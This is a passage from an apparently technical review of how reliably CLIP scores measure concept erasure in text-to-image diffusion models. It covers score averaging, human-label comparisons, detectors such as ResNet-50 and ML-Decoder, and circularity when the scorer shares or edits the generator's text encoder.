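Here $\text{CLIP}_p$ is the average for the artists whose styles the model should keep, and $\text{CLIP}_e$ is the average for the erased ones. An older method, Forget-Me-Not, scored 28.90 and 29.63, so $H_a = \text{CLIP}_p - \text{CLIP}_e$ was −0.73, and the erased styles matched their prompts slightly better than the preserved ones. Subtracting removes any offset that the two groups share, but not differences between the artists' names. A model can also still raise its $H_a$ by generating unrelated pictures for prompts that name erased artists.

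### What an average hides

If a share $q$ of the images still shows the target, the average score is

$$\bar s=q\,s_{\text{present}}+(1-q)\,s_{\text{absent}}$$

where $s_{\text{present}}$ and $s_{\text{absent}}$ are the average scores of images with and without the target. The value of $s_{\text{absent}}$ depends on what the model draws instead, so $\bar s$ doesn't determine $q$.

Average CLIP scores can be misleading. If images with the Eiffel Tower score 0.256 and unrelated ones score 0.111, as in Fuchi and Takagi's results, a model that drew the tower in half of its images and unrelated scenes in the other half would average about 0.184. That is lower than the averages for SPM, UCE and Fuchi and Takagi's method, so the model would rank above all three, even though their sample images showed no Eiffel Tower.

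A small minority of images that still show the concept is even easier to overlook. If the tower appeared in 5 per cent of the images, it would raise the average score by only 0.007. Yet a 5 per cent rate is a serious failure for someone who wants to keep a private person's face out of the generator.

Averaging over several concepts also hides differences between them, whatever the detector. After Bui and colleagues erased their 25 objects with ESD, the classifier still ranked the target among its top five predictions for about 22 per cent of the images. The figure was 10.8 per cent for musical instruments and 38.8 per cent for buildings.

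### Styles that CLIP barely links to a name

These problems matter more because CLIP does not always give high scores when the target is present. For artistic styles, the score depends on the artist. Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, tested this on 1,200 images from unedited Stable Diffusion. They used long prompts written for each of six styles, such as "Neon-lit cyberpunk cityscape by Kilian Eng", and compared each image with the full prompt, the name alone ("Kilian Eng") and the content alone ("Neon-lit cyberpunk cityscape"). The scores are cosines times 100, and the last column is the full-prompt score minus the content score.

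| Style | Full prompt | Name alone | Content alone | Gain from adding the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajin: Demi Human | 30.70 | 27.65 | 25.38 | 5.32 |
| Van Gogh | 33.66 | 30.36 | 28.62 | 5.04 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 34.63 | 31.13 | 31.09 | 3.54 |
| Kelly McKernan | 31.47 | 27.67 | 29.69 | 1.78 |
| Tyler Edlin | 30.63 | 23.67 | 30.12 | 0.51 |
| Kilian Eng | 29.87 | 25.08 | 30.54 | −0.67 |

For Van Gogh, the artist's name alone matches the images better than the scene description does, and adding the name to the description raises the score by 5 points. Adding the name raises the score by only half a point (0.005 in cosine similarity) for Tyler Edlin and lowers it for Kilian Eng.

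If an edit removes only Edlin's style and leaves the scene as it was, the full-prompt score may hardly change, because most of it came from the scene. A large drop more likely means that the scene has changed too. The test is therefore more sensitive to unwanted changes in the scene than to the erasure it is supposed to measure.

Scoring against the name alone doesn't solve the problem, because different artists start with different scores. The unedited model's images average 30.36 for Van Gogh but 23.67 for "Tyler Edlin", a score that would look like substantial erasure for Van Gogh. A researcher using a threshold of 25 would declare most of the Edlin images free of his style before editing the model.

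The low score could mean that CLIP doesn't connect Edlin's name with his style, or that Stable Diffusion never reproduced the style convincingly. Bui and colleagues didn't have people compare the images with Edlin's work, so their results don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the score can fall only a little when the style disappears.

Bui and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion. The full prompt got the highest of the three scores for every style except Kilian Eng's, which they took as support for using CLIP to evaluate style erasure. But all 1,200 images came from prompts that contained the artist's name. Without images of the same scenes in another style, the test can't show that the score falls when the style is gone.

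### The case for using CLIP anyway

The same group defends CLIP at more length in its other two papers. It starts by pointing out that no classifier covers every concept. Human ratings are slow and expensive and, Bui and colleagues add, easily biased.

The other automatic metrics don't show whether a particular concept is present. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. LPIPS measures how much an image differs from the one the original model generated, but an image can change a lot without losing the concept.

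*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* calls CLIP's score "the most suitable existing metric" for measuring concept erasure, but says the field still lacks a comprehensive one. It also warns that CLIP is less reliable for explicit content because CLIP's training set contained none. That reason is hard to check because OpenAI has not published the training data.

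This defence of CLIP is limited, because the group uses it only for styles, for which it knows of no reliable detector. It uses ResNet-50 for objects and NudeNet for nudity. Fuchi and Takagi agree that no existing metric measures how well a method has erased a concept, but the two sides disagree about whether an imperfect score is better than none.

The group also argues that long prompts written for each artist make the CLIP score more meaningful, but its own test of artist names gives reason to doubt this, at least for Edlin and Eng.

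The 2024 paper on hiding concepts introduces a method called KPOP and reports the following scores for images that should no longer show the erased artist's style. A higher LPIPS score means a bigger change from the original model's image.

| Method | CLIP score with the full prompt | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| KPOP | 21.24 ± 5.56 | 0.79 ± 0.10 |
| ESD | 23.56 ± 4.73 | 0.72 ± 0.11 |
| UCE | 24.47 ± 4.73 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |
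| Concept Ablation | 27.79 ± 4.67 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |

Bui and colleagues conclude that KPOP erases best because it has the lowest CLIP score, 2.32 points below ESD's. They don't define the ± in their scores, but it is probably the standard deviation across images. If so, the two sets of scores overlap heavily. If both are also roughly bell-shaped, a random KPOP image would score lower than a random ESD image only about 62 per cent of the time.

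The averages may still differ reliably. With 200 images for each of four artists, a gap of 2.32 would be far too large to be chance if the images were independent, but each prompt produced five images, so they are not fully independent. If the ± describes variation between artists instead, the gap could easily be chance. At best, the comparison supports the claim that KPOP lowers the average score more than ESD does on these prompts, not that it removes the style from more images.

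A wide spread of scores can also hide a minority of failures. For example, a fifth of the images might keep the style and score about 30, as the original model's do, while the rest score about 19, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. The whole set would then average 21.2, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, close to the published figures for KPOP. A set with no failures could produce the same two numbers.

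The drop is also large enough to suggest that many of KPOP's images lost the scene as well as the style. KPOP's average is about 10 points below the original model's. For the same four artists, the original model's images scored between 29.9 and 34.6 with the full prompt, and adding the artist's name contributed at most 3.5 points. That contribution is only a rough guide to how much losing the style would lower the score.

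Concept Ablation's result is consistent with the same suspicion. The method changed the images most, as measured by LPIPS, but had the highest CLIP score of the four methods. It may have failed to remove the styles, or it may have removed them while still drawing the requested scenes.

### From the images to the model

Even a perfect detector would show only that the target was missing from the images the researchers generated. They often want to claim that the model can no longer produce the target, but that claim is false if the target returns under a different prompt.

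Bui and colleagues erased five objects from image generators, then prompted the models with both the erased names and synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck". They classified the resulting images with ResNet-50. With Concept Ablation, the object's original name was among the top five labels for 3.2 per cent of the images when the prompt used the erased name, and for 32.6 per cent when it used a synonym. With ESD, the figure rose from 11.1 to 18.4 per cent. Testing only the erased names would have made Concept Ablation look like the better method.

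KPOP, which had the lowest CLIP score in the comparison of artistic styles, is designed to hide a concept from the public while letting its developers bring it back. They train the model together with a secret key, a set of learned vectors that they can add to the prompt's vectors in cross-attention. In their test on objects, ResNet-50 failed to rank the hidden object first in 99.2 per cent of the images made without the key, which would normally count as almost complete erasure. With the key, it ranked the object first in 71.5 per cent of images, close to the original model's 78.0 per cent. The key may hold some of the missing information, so the experiment doesn't prove that everything stayed in the model's weights.

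Other methods aim to remove concepts permanently. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) examined seven of them in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* and found that none had fully removed its target concepts from the model.

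## How accurate is CLIP on images from erased models?

CLIP recognises everyday objects well in images from unedited generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen erasure methods in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* and checked a CLIP classifier on 500 labelled images from the unedited model. The classifier recognised the object in 97.0 per cent of the images that contained it, and reported it in 0.55 per cent of those that didn't.

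CLIP's error rates on other images may not hold for images from an erased model. If CLIP misses a target that people see in the image (a missed detection), the erasure looks more successful than it was. If CLIP detects a target that people don't see (a false alarm), the erasure looks less successful.

### The EMMA classifier test

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, compared CLIP with human labels on images from erased models. EMMA is a benchmark of 206 concepts, and its designers needed an automatic way to recognise the everyday objects among them. They tried three candidates:

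- CLIP, with a cosine threshold of 0.265, so that it can report several objects in one image.
- ML-Decoder, a classifier trained on MS-COCO to list all the objects in a picture.
- ShareGPT4V, a model that writes long captions for images.

They used MACE, UCE and ESD to erase four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They prompted the erased models both with the object's name and with descriptions that avoided it. For each object and method, they picked 50 images at random and labelled the objects in them by hand. For comparison, they generated 50 images of each object with the original model. The table gives each classifier's average agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect.

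| Images from | CLIP | ML-Decoder | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.965 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| MACE | 0.488 | 0.681 | 0.354 |
| UCE | 0.515 | 0.653 | 0.355 |
| ESD | 0.519 | 0.698 | 0.395 |
| Average of the three erased models | 0.507 | 0.678 | 0.368 |

CLIP's agreement fell by almost half on images from erased models. ShareGPT4V was perfect on the original model's images but the worst of the three on the erased models' images, so a good result on the first set didn't predict a good one on the second.

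Each figure for an erased model is an average over 200 images, so its standard error is at most about 0.035. Chance can't explain the drop from 0.965, but it could explain the differences between MACE, UCE and ESD in the CLIP column.

Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder for their benchmark because it did best, so their main results for objects depend on a classifier with an agreement of 0.68. One of those results is that MACE removed the object from 98.6 per cent of images when the prompt named it.

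### What the agreement figure measures

An agreement of 0.507 doesn't mean that CLIP was right about the erased object half of the time. The measure is the Jaccard index, which compares two sets of labels. If $L_P$ is the set of objects that the classifier reports and $L_{GT}$ the set that people listed, then

$$\text{JSI}=\frac{|L_P\cap L_{GT}|}{|L_P\cup L_{GT}|}$$

The numerator counts the labels that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts those that appear in at least one. Suppose a researcher has erased "cat" and is checking images of a living room:

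| People's labels | CLIP's labels | Jaccard index | CLIP's answer about the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, couch | cat, couch | 1 | Correct |
| cat, couch | cat | 0.5 | Correct |
| cat, couch | couch | 0.5 | Missed detection |
| couch | cat, couch | 0.5 | False alarm |
| couch | couch, bed, chair | 0.33 | Correct |

Three of these images score 0.5, although CLIP is right about the cat in one, misses it in another and detects a cat that isn't there in the third. The last image scores lowest even though CLIP correctly detects no cat. If every image showed a single object and CLIP added one wrong label to each, it could be right about the erased object every time and still average 0.5. The published averages therefore don't give a rate of missed detections or show whether CLIP's errors made the erasures look better or worse. Wei and colleagues could work out both from their labels by scoring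 only the erased object.

Images without any listed object cause another problem. MACE replaces erased objects with "sky", and a person who labels a picture of an empty sky has nothing to list. If CLIP also detects nothing, the formula divides zero by zero. The paper doesn't explain how it scores such images. If the program gives them a 0, a correct answer counts as a complete failure. If CLIP detects even one object, the image scores 0. The original model would rarely produce such images from prompts like "an image of a cat", so they could lower the agreement mainly for erased models.

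The comparison also mixes the effect of erasure with the effect of the prompt, because the erased models received both names and descriptions while the original model received only names. Descriptions change the images even without erasure. In the benchmark's main results, ML-Decoder failed to find the requested object in 5.7 per cent of the original model's images when the prompt was the object's name, 29.3 per cent when it was a short description, and 23.2 per cent when it was a long one.

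One of the descriptions for "dog" mentions a playful companion eager for a game or a walk. An image generated from it might also include a ball, a bench or a frisbee, and each extra object gives CLIP another chance to make a labeling mistake. Some of CLIP's drop in accuracy may come from these busier scenes. To separate their effect from that of erasure, someone would have to label images that the original model generated from the same descriptions.

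The threshold of 0.265 clearly suits the original model's images of these four objects, but it may be too strict for an object that is only partly visible. The paper doesn't name the version of CLIP or explain the choice of threshold. The test covers only this way of using CLIP. Using CLIP to classify each image as "cat" or "animal", or averaging its scores over many images, could be more or less accurate.

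Despite these limits, the test shows that a classifier can agree almost perfectly with people on the original model's images but much less on an erased model's. Validating CLIP only on the original model therefore doesn't establish its accuracy on the erased model's images, which are the ones used to judge whether the erasure worked.

### Why erased models produce difficult images

The difficulty depends partly on what the erased model draws instead of the target. In the EMMA experiments, ESD replaced "cat" with an empty prompt, UCE with "animal" and MACE with "sky". Another furry animal looks much like a cat, so an image of one can cause a false alarm. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this as the reason a classifier still detected a few erased objects. The prompt "cat" sometimes produced a dog, which the classifier may have labeled a cat because of its animal shape.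 The paper doesn't count how often this happened.

An erased model may also keep some features of an object and lose others. After Wei and colleagues erased "apple" with MACE, UCE and ESD, the models had trouble drawing oranges and tended to produce orange-coloured pictures without the fruit's characteristic features. The erased logo of the car brand Lexus reappeared when the prompt described it briefly, but was ambiguous when the description was long. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, where a picture captioned "an orange" usually shows a whole orange, so its training did little to teach it when a half-formed orange no longer counts as one.

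The rest of the scene can also suggest the erased concept. Wang and colleagues found that models with "horse" erased could still generate horses for prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack". When erasure works on such a prompt, the image may show a jockey, a saddle and a track but no horse. CLIP represents the whole image as one vector, so these surroundings could raise the image's similarity to "horse".

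People may also disagree about such images. Human raters for *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) could label a picture "partial" as well as "safe" or "full". EMMA's labels have no middle category, and its paper doesn't report how many people labelled each image or how often they agreed. Some of the disagreement between CLIP and the labels may come from images on which two people would also disagree.

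These explanations are plausible but untested, since Wei and colleagues didn't sort CLIP's errors by the kind of image that caused them.

### CLIP compared with ResNet-50

A second classifier can show where CLIP's results are doubtful, even without human labels. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) evaluated seven erasure methods with both the CLIP score and a ResNet-50 classifier. The erased concepts were ten objects, such as "church" and "garbage truck", and three artistic styles. The CLIP score, computed with ViT-B/32, compares each image with a prompt such as "a picture of a garbage truck". ResNet-50's accuracy is the share of images for which it ranks the erased object first.

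Besides UCE and two versions of ESD, the comparison includes four other methods:

- Gradient ascent fine-tunes the generator to make pictures of the target less likely.
- Task Vector first trains the generator to draw the target better, then changes the weights in the opposite direction.
- RECE rewrites the cross-attention matrices repeatedly, each time removing text vectors that still bring the target back.
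- STEREO searches for prompts that bring the target back, and trains the model against them.

The researchers also attacked each erased model with textual inversion, which learns a new input vector from pictures of the target to make the model generate the target again. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | CLIP score, ordinary prompt | ResNet-50 accuracy, ordinary prompt | CLIP score, textual inversion | ResNet-50 accuracy, textual inversion |
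|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 0.6% | 22.7 | 0.6% |
| Task Vector | 23.1 | 2.2% | 25.1 | 6.2% |
| UCE | 22.4 | 4.4% | 30.7 | 71.2% |
| RECE | 21.2 | 4.0% | 29.2 | 58.2% |
| ESD, cross-attention | 21.1 | 3.6% | 30.6 | 65.9% |
| ESD, U-Net | 20.9 | 1.0% | 28.0 | 31.8% |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 0.0% | 24.5 | 6.3% |

With ordinary prompts, gradient ascent looks like the worst method by CLIP score but the second best by ResNet-50. UCE's images have lower CLIP scores than gradient ascent's, yet ResNet-50 finds the object in them about seven times as often. The rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with only seven methods.

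With textual inversion, the rank correlation rises to 0.96. The object comes back in 0.6 to 71.2 per cent of images, depending on the method, and both measures reflect the difference. With ordinary prompts, ResNet-50 finds the object in fewer than 5 per cent of images for every method, so most of the variation in CLIP scores must come from something else, probably what the models generate instead.

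Lu and colleagues report that Gradient ascent and Task Vector often replaced the target with one consistent alternative, while ESD produced more varied images. They interpret the consistent replacements as concepts close to the target. An image of something that only resembles a garbage truck would still get a fairly high CLIP score, which would explain why Gradient ascent and Task Vector have the highest scores in the first column.

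ResNet-50 could also be wrong. It ranked the requested object first in only about 78 per cent of the original model's images, and it may miss the object more often in images from erased models, as ML-Decoder did in the EMMA test. The two averages also cover different concepts, since only the CLIP score includes the three artistic styles. Because the two measures disagree, at least one must rank the methods badly, but identifying which would require human labels.

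Two automatic measures can make the same mistake, so agreement between them wouldn't show that they are accurate. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) shows images with similar classifier predictions even though people would see the erased concept more clearly in some than in others. These are illustrative examples, and the paper doesn't measure how common such cases are.

### Other checks against human judgement

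A brief search found no other study that compares CLIP's output for the target with human labels on images from erased models, though several studies do something similar.

Ren and colleagues asked 15 people to rank 50 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same harmful prompt after two different removal methods. The rankings agreed with the in-prompt CLIP score in 86.86 per cent of cases, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. This is good evidence for using the in-prompt score to compare such images, but that score doesn't test whether the target is present.

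*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) had three people judge 20 images from an original model and 20 from the model with "cat" erased by UCE, one of the combinations in the EMMA test. A majority recognised the cat in 18 of the original model's images and 1 of the erased model's. In 17 of the erased model's images, the setting and the other things in the prompt were still correct. UCE therefore doesn't always produce confusing scenes, at least for these prompts.

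The study doesn't report CLIP's answers for the same images. Even if it did, the erased model's ordinary output would provide only one cat to test for missed detections. A useful test needs many images in which the target survived, which researchers could get by using weaker erasures or by bringing the concept back. In the same study, an intervention inside the erased model raised the number of images with a recognisable cat to 12 of 20.

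People have also found errors in newer evaluators. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tests Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on 400 images from an original model and two erasure methods. People judged 211 of the images to be safe or only partial violations, and Qwen3-VL-8B put 51 of those, about 24 per cent, in neither category. It caught most of the images that people considered full violations but also gave that label to many others, so its errors tended to make erasure look less successful. CLIP's errors could make erasure look either more or less successful, and the EMMA results aren't enough to tell which.

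### Sexual content and other concepts that CLIP may not know

A scorer can also fail because it never learned the concept. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* gives this reason for distrusting CLIP on sexual content, but cites no source for its claim about CLIP's training data.

The same paper contains some indirect evidence about the text encoder. It lists the common English words whose vectors are most similar to that of "nudity", and the list begins with "naked", "sex", "hot", "sexual" and "breast". So the encoder connects the word with the right vocabulary. Its finer distinctions are less convincing:

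| Body part | Similarity to "nudity" |
|---|---|
| Female genitalia | 0.662 |
| Female breast | 0.656 |
| Male genitalia | 0.618 |
| Armpits | 0.614 |
| Feet | 0.612 |

In CLIP, the terms for male genitalia are barely closer to "nudity" than the terms for armpits or feet are. These figures compare words with other words, so they don't measure how well CLIP recognises nudity in an image. CLIP could have learned the associations between these words from captions of paintings or medical pictures.

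The paper uses CLIP on images from a model with "nudity" erased. The score for "naked" fell, as expected if CLIP recognises nudity. But the scores for "men", "women" and "person" also fell, so the erased model may have become worse at drawing people.

Some image filters offer another kind of indirect evidence. Unsafe Diffusion, for example, detects nudity from CLIP's image vectors, which could work only if those vectors contain some information about nudity. But a network trained on labelled examples can use information that a comparison with the single word "nudity" would miss, so a good filter wouldn't prove that the CLIP score is reliable.

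Researchers can test CLIP's reliability without access to its training data. They would have people label images from erased models as nude or not, then check how often CLIP's classifications matched the labels. Until someone does this, the claim that CLIP is unreliable for nudity remains plausible but unproven.

The paper uses NudeNet to measure nudity instead, but that detector's results depend heavily on its threshold. In 4,703 images from the original model, NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 16.7 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 and 2.0 per cent at 0.8.

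Other weaknesses in CLIP are easier to predict. OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, so its original versions can't have learned the name of a character created later. A newer image generator might draw that character well, but CLIP could still give the images a low score. Little-known artists may cause the same problem, as the scores for Tyler Edlin suggested.

A low detection rate on the original model is a warning sign for any scorer. In the EMMA benchmark, a detector trained on brand logos failed to find the requested logo in 57.3 per cent of the original model's images. Either Stable Diffusion drew the logos badly or the detector missed them. Either way, more than half of the images would count as successful erasures even though nothing had been erased. Wei and colleagues compared their candidate classifiers with human labels only for objects, so they did not measure CLIP's accuracy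 on erased logos, faces or artistic styles.

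## When does erasure alter or share the model that scores it?

Errors on unfamiliar images are one reason to doubt a low CLIP score. Another is that the scorer may not be independent of the erasure. A measurement can become circular in four ways:

- The edited text encoder also computes the score.
- The scorer is an unedited copy of the CLIP model that processes the generator's prompts.
- Researchers train a method, or choose its settings, with a CLIP similarity and then report that similarity as the result.
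- CLIP judges a filter that itself uses CLIP.

An edited scorer is the most serious of these problems, because the score can fall without any change in the images.

### When the edited encoder computes the score

The cosine of an image and a text is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, $v$ for the image and $t$ for the text. Suppose an erasure method retrains the text encoder, so that the target's name now gets the vector $t'$, and a researcher computes the score with this encoder. For the same image, the score changes by

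$$v\cdot t'-v\cdot t=v\cdot(t'-t)$$

The expression doesn't include the generator, so the score of a real photograph of the Eiffel Tower would also change by this amount.

A two-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be:

$$v=(1,\,0),\qquad t=(0.26,\,0.966),\qquad t'=(0.12,\,0.993)$$

For the same image, the original encoder gives a cosine of 0.26 and the edited one gives 0.12, so the score drops from 26 to 12 on the scale that multiplies cosines by 100. A small change in the text vector can cause this drop. Here the old and new text vectors have a cosine of 0.99, which is an angle of about 8 degrees.

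The score falls only if the edit turns the text vector away from the image's vector. If "Grumpy Cat" had exactly the same vector as "cat", the two labels would get the same score on every image, so the scores couldn't be used to choose between target and anchor.

In a real evaluation the images change as well. If $v$ comes from the original model's image and $v'$ from the erased model's, the total change is

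$$v'\cdot t'-v\cdot t=(v'-v)\cdot t+v'\cdot(t'-t)$$

The first term is the change in the images, measured with the original encoder, and the second is the effect of the altered text vector. Suppose the original model's image scores 0.26 with the original encoder, and the erased model's image scores 0.20 with the original encoder and 0.12 with the edited one. A paper that reported a drop from 0.26 to 0.12 would be combining a drop of 0.06 from the change in the image with a drop of 0.08 from the edited encoder.

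Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) report results in *CLIPErase* that show the same effect on real photographs. They edited CLIP to forget chosen classes of CIFAR-100, then had it classify photographs from that dataset. One method they compared, gradient ascent, trains a model to make more errors on the classes it should forget. It reduced CLIP's accuracy on those classes from 86.1 to 4.4 per cent, and on all the other classes from 72.9 to 5.2 per cent. Someone who tested an unedited generator with this damaged CLIP would conclude that nearly every concept was gone.

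### Why researchers are unlikely to make this mistake by accident

Stable Diffusion 1.x comes with neither CLIP's image encoder nor the projection matrix that the CLIP score needs, so a researcher has to load a complete CLIP model to compute a score. Common evaluation software loads one by name with the published weights, so the scorer is a separate copy that the erasure hasn't changed.

A score is circular only if someone copies the edited weights into the complete CLIP model or uses a method that edits a complete CLIP from the start. The fact that a paper's method edits the text encoder is not enough to show that the paper made this error. Readers can rule it out only if the paper or its code identifies the scorer's weights.

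### Methods that edit the text encoder

Fuchi and Takagi erase a concept by reversing Stable Diffusion's ordinary training, which lowers the U-Net's error in estimating the noise in a captioned picture. They caption four photographs of the target with templates such as "a photo of a" followed by its name, then adjust the text encoder to raise that error while keeping the U-Net fixed. They stop after four or five passes through the photographs, or eight to ten updates, so that the encoder doesn't change too much. The procedure takes 7 to 8 seconds.

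Their paper reports CLIP scores for the erased concepts but doesn't specify which CLIP weights were used for scoring. This matters most for "Monet style", where their method had the lowest score, 0.179, compared with 0.276 for the original model and 0.235 for SPM. An edited scorer could account for part of that drop. It is more likely that they used an unedited CLIP, because the same table covers three methods that don't edit the encoder, and using one such scorer would have been the simplest way to compare all the methods.

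The paper reports a second check that doesn't depend on CLIP's text encoder. The researchers erased ten ImageNet classes, generated 100 images for each, and classified the images with EVA02, an accurate ImageNet classifier. On average, EVA02 recognised the object in 85 per cent of the original model's images and 2.6 per cent of the erased models' images. An edit to CLIP can't change EVA02's labels for a given image, so the images must have changed. But the paper also shows church and parachute as examples of failed erasure, and EVA02 found neither object in the 100 test images for each class. Either the examples came from different settings or the classifier missed some objects.

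DiffQuickFix, by Basu and colleagues, changes a single weight matrix in the encoder's first self-attention layer. Fuchi and Takagi cite its evaluation as one of those they followed in using the CLIP score, so the same question arises about which weights were used to compute its scores. Fuchi and Takagi also tried updating the same matrix by gradient ascent, but the model still drew Snoopy. DiffQuickFix computes its update differently, so this result doesn't show that DiffQuickFix fails.

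Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, edit the encoder to resist adversarial prompts. Many erased models draw the target again when an attacker adds a few well-chosen tokens to the prompt. Their method, AdvUnlearn, repeats two steps:

1. It searches for a vector that, placed before the prompt, makes the current model draw the target.
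2. It trains the text encoder with ESD's loss so that this altered prompt stops working. A second loss term keeps the model's noise estimates for ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

They use NudeNet, a ResNet-50 and a painting-style classifier, not CLIP, to decide whether the target is gone. The CLIP score measures only how well the model follows 10,000 ordinary captions, and it fell from 0.311 to 0.290 when they erased nudity. They don't name the scorer's weights either, but an edited scorer would affect only the caption score, not the erasure results.

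CLIPErase edits a complete CLIP, including the image encoder, so an edited scorer is readily available. Its loss has three parts. For the pairs that CLIP should forget, it is the average dot product of image and caption:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{n=1}^{N_f}v_n\cdot t_n$$

Training lowers this average. The other two parts are CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss on the remaining pairs and a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on those pairs.

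After this training, CLIP classified none of the photographs from the forgotten CIFAR-100 classes correctly. This is a fair test of whether CLIP still connects those pictures with their names, and would be circular only as evidence about what a generator draws. CLIP's accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep also rose, from 72.9 to 91.0 per cent, probably because it had trained on CIFAR-100 pictures of them. The edited CLIP would therefore score images differently from the original even for concepts that nobody wanted to erase.

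Yang and colleagues put the edited text encoder into Stable Diffusion, generated images from captions that mentioned the target, and checked them with an object detector, YOLOv5. It detected apples in 2 per cent of the images, down from 100 per cent with the original encoder. For bicycles, chairs and elephants, the rates fell from between 84 and 90 per cent to between 6 and 8 per cent.

| Method | What it edits | Evidence that the generator lost the target | Weights behind the CLIP score |
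|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchi and Takagi's method | Text encoder | CLIP score, EVA02 | Not named |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | NudeNet, ResNet-50, style classifier | Not named; used only for ordinary captions |
| CLIPErase | Both CLIP encoders | YOLOv5 | No CLIP score for generated images |

None of these papers appears to have scored its generated images with an edited encoder, and all three include evidence from a model other than CLIP.

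### Changes in the text vector and changes in the images

A researcher might also treat movement of the text vector as evidence of erasure, without scoring any images. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a case where the text measurement moved but the images stayed much the same. They left the weights unchanged and added an instruction to the prompt, such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh", before asking for a picture of him.

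They used Stable Diffusion 1.5's own text encoder to compare each prompt with a plain description of the concept. The instruction lowered the similarity by an average of 0.045 across ten concepts. They then generated eight images per concept with each type of prompt and scored them with a separate CLIP model. The average score fell by only 0.0006, and the sample images still showed the concepts.

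The sizes of the two changes aren't directly comparable, because similarities between texts are much higher than similarities between images and texts. But the control prompts support the same conclusion. A prompt that only repeated the concept's name was about as close to the plain description as the prompt with the instruction was, so most of the drop probably came from the rewording.

AdvUnlearn's encoder is a second example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained it in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase nudity, then moved it unchanged into three other generators. They attacked each one with adversarial prompts and used NudeNet to count the attacks that succeeded.

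| Generator | Attack success, original encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.7% | 16.2% |
| Protogen | 83.1% | 43.0% |
| DreamShaper | 90.1% | 61.3% |

The edited encoder gives the same vector for a given prompt in all four generators, so measuring the encoder alone can't explain why the attack succeeded almost four times as often in DreamShaper as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fuchi and Takagi had also moved their edited encoder into other generators, and they concluded from sample images that a concept erased from an encoder is sure to be gone from any model that uses that encoder. AdvUnlearn's results contradict that conclusion, at least when someone searches for prompts that bring the concept back.

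### Edits to the denoising network

ESD, UCE, MACE and SPM do not change CLIP, so $t'=t$ and the term $v\cdot(t'-t)$ is zero even if a researcher scores the images with the generator's own encoder. The usual forms of Concept Ablation also avoid this problem, but the variant that edits a text embedding inside the encoder does not.

This fully resolves the concern that the scorer was edited, but the generator and the scorer can still share an unedited text encoder.

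### When the generator and the scorer share a text encoder

Suppose researchers edit the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and score its images with an unedited CLIP ViT-L/14. The generator and the scorer then use the same text encoder. The scorer uses only one of the 77 vectors that the U-Net receives for each prompt, so it has no information about the text that the generator lacks. If the encoder gives two descriptions nearly the same 77 vectors, the generator will draw similar pictures for both, and the scorer will hardly distinguish the descriptions.

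If the generator and scorer share an encoder that barely separates an artist's name from other names, the generator wouldn't reliably draw the artist's style when prompted with the name, and the scorer wouldn't reliably connect the style with the name. The score would be low before and after the edit. But the U-Net might still be able to produce the style, and an attacker could find another input that brings it out. The scorer could easily miss the style if it returned, because it relies on the same uninformative name.

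Stable Diffusion and the scorer overlap only partly. Stable Diffusion doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, so the scorer can misjudge images for reasons unrelated to the generator. The U-Net can also use details that are present in the text encoder's 77 output vectors but missing from the end-of-text token's vector, so the generator might draw something that the scorer's text vector doesn't represent.

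Das and colleagues see the overlap as an advantage, which makes sense for a filter because it has to cover whatever users might ask the generator to draw. In an evaluation, the same overlap makes the scorer less likely to detect something the prompts failed to test.

There is only indirect evidence that shared gaps affect published scores. Fuchi and Takagi describe a comparison by Saharia and colleagues between CLIP's text encoder and T5, a language model trained only on text. Generators using the two encoders scored about equally on automatic measures such as FID and the CLIP score, but people preferred the results with T5. A scorer that shares CLIP's weaknesses might well fail to detect an improvement over CLIP. But FID, which doesn't use the prompt, didn't detect the improvement either, so both measures may have been too coarse.

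A generator that uses only T5 or a general language model to encode text shares no text encoder with CLIP. The CLIP scorer still has gaps, but there is less reason to expect the generator to have the same ones. Stable Diffusion 3 combines CLIP encoders with T5, so it avoids only part of the overlap.

A generator can still depend on CLIP through its training data, whatever text encoder it uses. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, a web collection that was filtered with CLIP to remove pictures that matched their captions poorly. This filtering leaves fewer training examples of things CLIP doesn't recognise.

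The erasure experiments described here don't show how much difference using another encoder would make. Fuchi and Takagi expected their method to work on encoders such as T5, but they had no access to a suitable generator. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond encoders like CLIP's.

### When a CLIP similarity is also the training target

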